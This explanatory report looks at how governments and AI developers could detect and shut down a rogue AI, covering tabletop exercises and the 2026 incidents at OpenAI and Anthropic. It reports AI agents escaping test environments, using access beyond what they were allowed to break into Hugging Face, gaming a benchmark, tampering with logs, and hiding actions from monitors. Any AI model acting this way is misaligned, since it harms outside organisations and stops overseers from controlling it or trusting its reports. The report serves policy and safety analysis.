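Every group wanted to attack the AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then, because the agents had spread so far. In one session, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications networks governments would need to coordinate with each other.

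In every session, some players argued that the United States would need AI to defend itself against attacks like this, and they wanted a plan for continuing AI research during the crisis. So people who agreed that the rogue agents were an enemy could still disagree about whether to switch off other powerful AIs. A defensive AI might be the best tool available, but the authorities might not be able to trust it either.

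Players in two sessions discussed what to ask of the public, but neither session reached a consensus. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines. Others objected that people might wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

### How much weight the exercise can bear

Smith and colleagues call their findings an initial view and do not claim to predict how a government would behave. The exercise is limited evidence about whether humans could stop a hostile AI.

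At the start of the second turn, RAND told the players who was responsible, which was the hardest question. In reality, evidence might accumulate slowly, and some officials might never accept it. The players' readiness to work with China in the second turn shows what they wanted once they had been given the answer.

No Chinese officials took part either, so while the players could say they wanted to cooperate, nobody could find out whether China would believe them, ask for something in return or use the crisis to its own advantage.

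The AI followed a prepared story and could not change its plans in response to the players, which probably made the exercise too easy in one respect. It was also very hard, because the agents were already everywhere by the second turn. The players' pessimism at that point came largely from the scenario, so it is little evidence of how likely an AI is to spread that far or whether isolating data centres in the first few hours would work.

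RAND also designed the exercise to find out what capabilities and plans the players felt they lacked, so it was bound to produce a list of gaps. Two-thirds of the players were analysts, and nobody in a two-hour game risks losing their job or their electricity. Smith and colleagues report what players discussed, but not how many favoured each option.

The finding about attribution is more reliable than the rest because it doesn't depend on how many players held a view. Anyone can see that mobilising against China would make it harder to cooperate with China. The doubts about a shutdown are also credible, since former senior officials would be more likely than most people to know about a working plan, although they might not have been free to mention a classified one.

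RAND suggested that it might rerun the scenario with quick attribution or better-protected infrastructure, which would help show how much difference each makes. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control draws on 26 later games, held between June 2025 and February 2026, but those games used five other scenarios, so they do not repeat the original test.

### Exercises in Europe and elsewhere

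RAND Europe worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, to run exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the results.

The scenario was about criminals misusing an AI, so these exercises don't show how the officials would have treated a hostile one. The criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards and published its weights, so the government could no longer limit the damage by pressuring one company.

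The officials still ran into problems that would also arise with a hostile AI. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on its developer, which had an interest in playing down the risk. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. A cabinet in that position might want very strong evidence before ordering a shutdown.

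The officials thought international cooperation was necessary, but negotiations were too slow for the crisis. They also had to decide whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly with adversaries. Sharing it widely might help everyone find the threat, but would also reveal what each government knew and where it was vulnerable.

A smaller exercise in Washington did involve a possible loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a workshop held that April at a Johns Hopkins University symposium. Participants played US agencies and foreign governments, including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence about an incident at a leading AI company, then signs of foreign interference and hints that China might have built AGI. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in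 place—no plan, no manual". The institute concluded that existing ways of responding to crises might be too slow for AI, but its account does not include what the teams decided. The exercise is also poor evidence of what Beijing would do, since China's role was played by workshop participants in Washington.

AI companies are also rehearsing for crises, as Curi (2026) reported for Axios in October 2026 in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, the scenarios include a rogue AI disrupting banks, telecommunications, power or water. Companies have also considered how to educate Congress after a major incident, when it might try to slow or stop AI development. OpenAI said that its exercises cover a range of possibilities, which it does not regard as inevitable.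 If companies prepare their case to Congress before officials prepare a shutdown plan, the companies may be better placed to shape what happens in the days after an incident.

### Government plans for loss of control

In July 2025, RAND published recommendations for governments and AI developers on preparing for a loss of control:

- To detect an incident, they should agree on what counts as loss of control and what evidence would reveal it. Developers and researchers should build better standard tests, and governments should encourage information sharing and track computing resources.
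- To escalate it, developers should write clear procedures and practise them regularly. Governments should consider mandatory reporting of risks and incidents, and should protect employees who raise the alarm.
- To contain it, developers should prepare measures that they can use quickly and adapt. They should also fund or carry out research into containment, and governments should help to protect model weights from theft.

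The advice on containment is the least specific, because nobody yet knows how to contain a capable AI reliably. RAND considers firewalls and malware detection essential but says they may not be enough. Gruetzemacher complains that research on loss of control is almost entirely about preventing it, with little on what to do once it has happened.

The threshold for escalation has to be low enough to leave time for a response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a severity scale on which Level 5 means that corrective measures no longer work, so a government that waited until then to declare an emergency could do little about it. The institute expects loss of control to develop gradually in most cases, which would allow officials to act at a lower level, whereas the players in Robot Insurgency had a week.

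By late October 2026, no government appears to have published a complete plan of the kind RAND recommends, though several had adopted parts of one. China had made some of the clearest preparations. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. A national standards committee drafted an emergency response guide for generative AI services in December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025, but the guide falls well short of a plan for finding and stopping an escaped AI.

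California and the European Union have focused on developers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, including a loss of control that kills or injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) mentions the bill among recent legal frameworks relevant to loss of control. The EU's voluntary code of practice requires developers who sign it to assess and manage the risk of loss of control. Such rules should help officials find out about an incident, but officials still need to know how to respond.

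*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) recommended that the US federal government plan for three scenarios, including loss of control over AI, using methods borrowed from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has run two exercises with companies and foreign partners, according to the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, but these focused on AI security incidents rather than loss of control.

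On 16 October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published ten practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend drills, severity scores, outside auditors and ways to stop an agent quickly. They also advise organisations to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. The practices cover much of what RAND asked of developers, but companies don't have to follow them.

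The agencies also define a "control incident" as one in which an AI takes significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise its operator's controls. If an attacker secretly gave the AI its orders, for example by hiding them in a web page it read, its actions count as instructed. Investigators would therefore need to rule out a human attacker before they could be sure they were dealing with a control incident. A government that used this definition to trigger an emergency shutdown would have to wait for them to do so, so it would do better to isolate the affected machines while investigators looked for the cause.

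## How companies and governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents escaped their developers' controls and broke into other organisations' systems. Unlike officials ordering a shutdown in an exercise, the people in charge had to decide how much real, valuable work to stop.

### Shlegeris's prediction

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had already doubted that developers would stop. His essay *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024) imagines a company whose AI does most of its research. Staff catch the AI planting a disguised bug that would have given it control of the machines it runs on. The safety team wants to switch it off and investigate. Other staff reply that the AI was probably imitating something in its training data, that one incident proves little, and that less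 careful competitors are only months behind. Shlegeris worried that the second group would win the argument, and win it again after an investigation found more suspicious behaviour.

Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* had proposed a simple policy, the "catch-then-shut-down plan", in which a developer stops using a model it catches trying to escape. Redwood thought developers might plausibly adopt this policy, and acknowledged that it could sound like an absurdly weak thing to ask of them. A later post, *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, discusses developers who knowingly keep using an AI that schemes against them. It suggests that such a developer might at least spend a much larger share of its resources on reducing the danger. This middle course between ignoring an escape attempt and retiring the AI turned out to be close to what happened in 2026.

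### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, several OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit security flaws, with fewer safeguards on them than usual. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company had used only internally. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

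The main dates, mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, are:

- **May:** The behaviour that later led to the attack appears in OpenAI's research environment.
- **11–13 July:** The agents attack Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.
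- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs.

OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that it was the attacker. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reconstructed the discovery from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. He wrote that the company asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials that its agents had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

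Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop adds that OpenAI blamed the breach as much on a failure of alignment as on a failure of security. By that account, better security alone would not have been enough, because the models were also trying to do things their developers did not want.

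Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

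The agents were trying to do well on a test called ExploitGym. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes that within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any of its tasks. They then spent days looking for ways to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

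In late July, Fortune (2026) had reported a slightly different explanation, that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". In both explanations, the agents attacked to get a better score, but investigators took more than a month to settle on the later one, even with the developer's cooperation and access to the agents' written reasoning. A government deciding whether an AI was hostile might not have that cooperation or access.

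The attack is also evidence on whether AIs would work together without being told to, which Karnofsky could only guess at. Hundreds of them did, but at least one refused. A comment on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong quotes an agent that judged another's activity to be malicious and decided not to take part. Its refusal did not stop the attack. If people are counting on a copy to betray the others, it has to warn someone who will act.

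OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out May and June, when the company was missing the warning signs. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A LessWrong commenter argued that OpenAI should give neutral investigators the kind of access and independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, or that the law should force it to.

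The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports a similar request from METR, which wants outsiders to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data. METR had already documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, including faked results and escapes from tests. So developers had seen the kinds of behaviour involved in the July attack before, though the attack was unusual in its scale.

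### What the companies stopped, and for how long

Even before OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face, it had temporarily suspended internal use of a model built to work on a task for a long time. In a July 2026 post, OpenAI explained that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying to get around it. The suspension shows some willingness to act on a warning before anyone outside the company was hurt, though it did not prevent the attack.

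After the attack, the pauses became larger.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned frontier training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity evaluations, and its riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks for the riskier environments |
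| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. An agent can learn during this stage that cheating earns rewards, so it was sensible to pause it.

OpenAI also stopped running its frontier models on research machines for some work that could execute code. In an August statement, it wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figure for the cost, and a company has reason to stress its sacrifices. Still, even a two-week delay is a real loss for a developer in a close race.

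OpenAI's summer pause was partial. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Smaller training runs had already resumed by 18 August, when OpenAI announced the pause, and Fortune reported that other research and work on customer products had continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the largest run restarted on 28 August. Six days later, according to AFP, the company began rolling out its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers.

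OpenAI also put more resources into safety, as Redwood's later post had suggested a developer might. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company increased the computing power it devotes to understanding how its systems reason and act. At the same briefing, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to make progress and to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI. This resembles the argument about competitors in Shlegeris's essay, although Pachocki was explaining new safety rules, not opposing them.

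On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet despite the earlier fixes. OpenAI reacted much faster this time, stopping the affected run and beginning a broader pause that lasted until 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that during the pause it set teams of agents to break out of its research systems, and that some of them reached the internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses they had found. It said it had found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

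Outsiders have not confirmed that the repairs worked. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked this. The next day OpenAI announced that it had restarted training 22 days earlier, so it was too late for anyone to argue against the restart before it happened.

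OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, at least for a while, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in September 2026. The company had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This is the clearest case of a developer giving up expected income because a model misbehaved. But no customers depended on the model yet, and a developer can still use a withheld model for its own research.

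On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes the pauses in the table. Two competing developers therefore slowed some of their riskiest work in the same summer. But each had just had an embarrassing failure, so this doesn't show that either would have paused because of an incident at the other.

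### How long the people affected waited to hear

A developer that finds its AI in someone else's systems has to tell the owner, who may be the only one able to remove it. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as part of a review that was still going on three months after the attack.

Governments were not always told quickly either. In 2026, the Australian government was notified of an incident involving a portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, weeks after the incident was discovered. By comparison, the whole attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. A more capable AI could become impossible to contain during a delay of weeks.

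A company can delay a warning without acting in bad faith. Investigators may need time to find out which systems an agent touched, lawyers will want to check the wording, and a false alarm would embarrass the company and alarm the public. These reasons would also apply to a hostile AI in its early stages, when the evidence is unclear. A rule requiring developers to warn those affected within a day, even if they knew very little, would reduce the temptation to wait.

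### Calls to slow down

The incidents led some employees of AI companies to ask for restraint, and they set out their concerns in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their support matters because a shutdown needs engineers to carry it out. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had pressed the board to bring back Sam Altman, but by 2026 some employees were pressing for caution.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

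1. Developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies.
2. The industry coordinates how fast it makes progress.
3. Governments cooperate globally.

According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Three rivals had publicly taken the same side within days, which is more agreement than one would expect from Shlegeris's essay.

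But they promised only to let evaluators in, which a company can do alone. That is much less of a burden than slowing down, and it doesn't drive customers to a competitor. Slowing down is worthwhile for each company only if the others do it too, as in an assurance game. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not promise to join. ETV Bharat reports that he implied there was no need for the whole industry to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. But if each developer decides for itself when to wait, the speed of development depends on the least worried one.

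The evaluators could still make a later agreement easier. A developer considering a pause wants to know whether its rivals have really paused, and an evaluator working inside a rival's offices could tell it, if allowed to report what they see. The terms OpenAI set for METR's investigation suggest that companies will want to limit such reporting.

### The US government's answer

President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. Days later, he promised never to "stifle" AI.

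On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor might help a board learn about a dangerous AI sooner, but the board would still decide whether to stop.

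The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, can force companies to answer questions. On 30 September, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, so it does not appear to have been a response to the attack. Such an inquiry can lead to penalties or new rules over months or years, which is too slow to stop an AI during an emergency.

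By November Trump sounded somewhat more open to regulation. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* that he would accept "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition matters because switching off the leading AI systems would probably destroy that much value. An optimist could reply that Trump was talking about precautions in normal times, and that a president under attack would weigh the loss differently.

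Others in Washington wanted much more. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had written that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than they are. Four months after the attack, elected politicians still disagreed about whether to act on this danger at all.

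### Talks between the United States and China

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the United States and China, the countries with the most advanced AI industries, held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Shortly afterwards, Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place by November. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), China's foreign ministry said it was willing to continue but wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

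In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides in the talks to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It was also unclear how serious an incident had to be to trigger one. The Hugging Face attack might not have qualified, and even if it had, Washington could not have warned Beijing about OpenAI's agents until OpenAI knew they were responsible.

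Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is the closest the two rival governments have come to naming a common enemy.

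VOA points out that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would check compliance. Keeping a person in charge of military decisions makes it less likely that an AI will start a war on a government's behalf, but the agreement does not oblige either government to switch off an AI that has escaped.

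Meanwhile the two countries kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese firms could rent in data centres abroad. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argued that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. By that reasoning, a joint shutdown would make the United States less safe unless it could be sure China's models were off too.

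The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece published by the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued that the governments should now discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the dialogue from warning each other about accidents to preventing them, and it would ask both governments to put limits on their own companies.

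### Two readings of the year

An optimist can point out that developers stopped expensive work without a regulator ordering them to. OpenAI's two pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, took up 25 of the 73 days between when it traced the July attack and when it returned to full training on 1 October. It also learned from experience. In July it took a week to find out that its agents were responsible for the attack, while in September it began a pause on the day of the incident. Competitors who rarely agree in public accepted that the industry was moving too fast, and the US and Chinese governments began to build a channel that had not existed a year before. All this followed an attack with no reported deaths.

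A pessimist can answer that the pauses were partial, short and voluntary. The companies chose what to stop, judged when it was safe to start again and, in October, told the public three weeks later. They kept their products on the market. The September incident suggests that OpenAI had restarted too early in August. A company whose agents have just hacked a neighbour also has selfish reasons to pause, such as lawsuits and lost customers. Those reasons would be weaker if the harm fell on strangers or lay in the future.

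The pessimist's weakest argument is that the pauses were short. A pause should end once the problem is fixed, and 11 days might be enough to fix a configuration error. It is more worrying that nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the problem was fixed. The talks are weak evidence for the optimist because nobody has shown that the attack caused them, and governments that agree to share warnings have not yet agreed to give anything up.

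Shlegeris was too pessimistic about the first few weeks, when the people who wanted to stop and investigate won some arguments at OpenAI and Anthropic. He seems more accurate about what came next, since development resumed while investigators were still finding weaknesses. But his essay was about an AI with its own plan to escape, while OpenAI's agents were trying to get a high test score. In his story, the staff who want to carry on say that the AI's behaviour has a more innocent explanation, and in 2026 there was good evidence for one.

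The 2026 incidents did not test whether humanity would unite against a hostile AI. The rogue agents did real harm, but nobody has shown that they were hostile to humanity or would have fought to stay running. People might respond far more forcefully to an AI that was trying to kill them, but stopping it would also be much harder. In 2026, OpenAI wanted its agents to stop, owned the machines they ran on and could read much of what they had written to each other, and no government had to persuade another to switch anything off.

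## Whether an AI in known data centres could be switched off

Even if investigators had a complete list of the machines running a hostile AI, no copy had escaped and the developer was willing to help, someone would still have to decide how much to switch off. Stopping one agent might inconvenience a single customer, while closing every data centre could stop banks from working.

### Five levels of shutdown

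As Axios points out, unplugging one machine would not switch off a powerful AI, because it runs on many computers at once. People could respond at any of five levels. The times in the table are rough estimates that assume everyone cooperates.

| Action | Who can take it | Time needed | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a session | The developer, or the customer using the agent | Seconds to minutes | One customer's task |
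| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them | Minutes to hours | Other software that uses them |
| Withdraw the model | The developer and the cloud companies that sell it | Hours | Every product built on the model |
| Cut power to a site | The site's owner or its electricity supplier | Minutes to days | Everything else the site runs |
| Close all sites | Governments | Unknown | Most AI services and many ordinary online ones |

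Companies already sell tools for the first two levels. According to Axios, the software company MuleSoft has an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account. It then blocks the passwords, access keys and other credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims this works even if the agent tries to evade it. But ending one session does little against a hostile model, because every other session runs on the same weights.

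Revoking credentials leaves the AI running, so it can look for another way in. On 5 July, for example, OpenAI's security team began removing credentials that the company's agents had exposed, and it then rebuilt the server the agents had been misusing. OpenAI reports that by 8 July the agents had found a new route to the internet and set up another message board. They broke into Hugging Face three days later.

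Withdrawing a model from customers may not stop it either. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers. OpenAI eventually quarantined its weights, which is closer to what stopping a hostile AI would require.

Data centres have batteries and generators to protect them from power cuts, and some have their own gas turbines, so anyone cutting off the grid supply would have to turn those off too. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites drawing 75 megawatts or more to let the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. Legislators wrote it for electricity shortages, and a site with a full tank of diesel could keep computing for a day or more after being disconnected.

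A sudden shutdown of many sites could also endanger the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to their own generators at almost the same moment. Demand fell by about 1,500 MW, and grid operators had to act to keep the voltage from rising too high. Closing every large AI site would remove several times as much demand, though across many grids, so it would be safer to close them in stages over an hour or more.

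### How many sites and owners would have to act

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate the size of AI data centres. In late November 2026 its dataset covered 99 sites. Their computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts (GW) between them, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overheads, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. These were the largest:

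| Site | US state | Owner | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 824 MW |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW |

Five owners could switch off about 28% of the tracked capacity by closing one site each. Most of the tracked sites are in the United States, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. This supports the optimists' case, because one government has authority over a large share of the largest data centres.

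The other 72% would take more work to switch off because it is spread across 94 sites, which average about 120 MW each. Epoch's dataset also covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of one of Epoch's analyses. The world would have about 380 sites if the untracked ones were as large on average as the tracked ones, and more than 1,200 if they were a quarter of the size. The higher number is probably closer, because Epoch looked for the largest sites first.

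Any list would also go out of date quickly. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW in early November, 300 MW less than the dataset gave a few weeks later. Epoch also expects about one in five of its estimates to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

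Stopping one AI would require closing only the sites it uses, and its developer should know which those are. But developers often rent their sites. Anthropic, for example, uses New Carlisle, which belongs to Amazon, and Colossus 1, which belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. If the developer refused to shut the AI down, officials would need to order the sites' owners to do it, and an owner might not be able to tell which of its machines were running the AI.

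### Redundancy

British officials once asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. His answer, *Can’t we just unplug it?*, describes six properties that make a system hard to switch off:

- **Rapidity:** it becomes powerful before anyone can react.
- **Imperceptibility:** people don't notice its power or its harmful aims.
- **Robustness:** it keeps working when parts of it fail.
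- **Dependence:** people would suffer if it stopped.
- **Defence:** it can resist or punish attempts to stop it.
- **Expansionism:** it copies itself or grows.

Sourbut thinks any one of these could be sufficient if it were strong enough. Robustness and dependence are most relevant to an AI in known data centres, because developers and customers create them for ordinary commercial reasons.

AI services are robust mainly because of redundancy, which means having spare parts that take over when others fail. Software engineers consider it a serious flaw if one failure can stop a whole service, so they keep copies of a model at several sites. When one site goes down, software automatically sends its customers to another. Engineers also plan for someone unplugging some of their machines. The system responds the same way whether a storm cuts the power or an official does it because they are worried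 about the AI.

Redundancy matters most to people trying to stop an AI from outside. Suppose officials send an order to every site that holds a copy, and each site has an independent 99% chance of carrying it out. The chance that they all do so is about 82% with 20 sites and about 37% with 100. One failure would leave a working copy, and the developer's software might start directing customers to it.

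The developer has a much easier task, because the software that spreads a model across many sites can also withdraw it from all of them. Sourbut says it is unclear how to reduce the redundancy problem, but a central stop command would help a great deal. The command would work only if that software still obeyed the developer, so people would need to check the machines afterwards and be able to turn them off by hand.

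### Dependence

People who depend on an AI are unwilling to switch it off, even when the switch works. Sourbut compares such an AI to a bank that is "too big to fail" because its collapse would hurt too many others. Everyone who would lose something in a shutdown has a reason to resist it, and even those who favour it might disagree about who should bear the losses.

Switching off a leading model would now affect a great many people. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had deployed its Claude Fable 5 model to "hundreds of millions of people". Two months later Reuters reported, citing a source, that the company's revenue had passed $65 billion a year, or about $180 million a day. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also rents it computers, so it could lose money both as an investor and as a supplier if the company's models were switched off.

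Critical services are harder to count. A hospital may rely on an AI without knowing it, because the AI is inside software the hospital bought. The effects of an outage can also spread far. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business in one region, northern Virginia, disrupted banks, messaging apps and British government websites for much of a day. Few users probably knew that these services depended on computers in Virginia.

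Switching to an older model would reduce the harm from a shutdown. Customers could keep working with the older model if developers had kept it ready and had no reason to distrust it. Hospitals and banks could also practise working without AI, as they already prepare for power cuts. Sourbut likewise suggests planning ahead to reduce the damage.

He expects emotional attachment to create as much pressure as money does, and thinks it is risky to let people regard AIs as friends or partners. One of his readers went further, predicting that people would find a shutdown unthinkable even if they all agreed there was a 1% chance of the AI causing human extinction. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million deaths on average. Preventing that would justify enormous disruption, but politicians often find such choices hard because the disruption would be certain and immediate,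 while the deaths would probably never happen.

Dependence also grows over time. An AI released last week is much easier to withdraw than one that has run payroll systems for three years, so an official who is unsure has a reason to act early.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Companies have withdrawn AI systems before. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, less than a day after launch, because users had taught it to post racist messages. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. Later that year, the robotaxi company Cruise stopped all its driverless cars in the United States after one of them dragged a pedestrian.

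The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a better test because a government forced a leading developer to withdraw its most capable model. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that wanted to find weaknesses in their own software.

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace the suspension to a chance remark. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify security flaws in software. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they asked him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

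The next day went roughly as follows. The account of the early events comes mostly from unnamed sources quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

1. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, without success.
2. At 1 p.m. in Washington, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a threat to national security.
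3. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without the government's approval. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.
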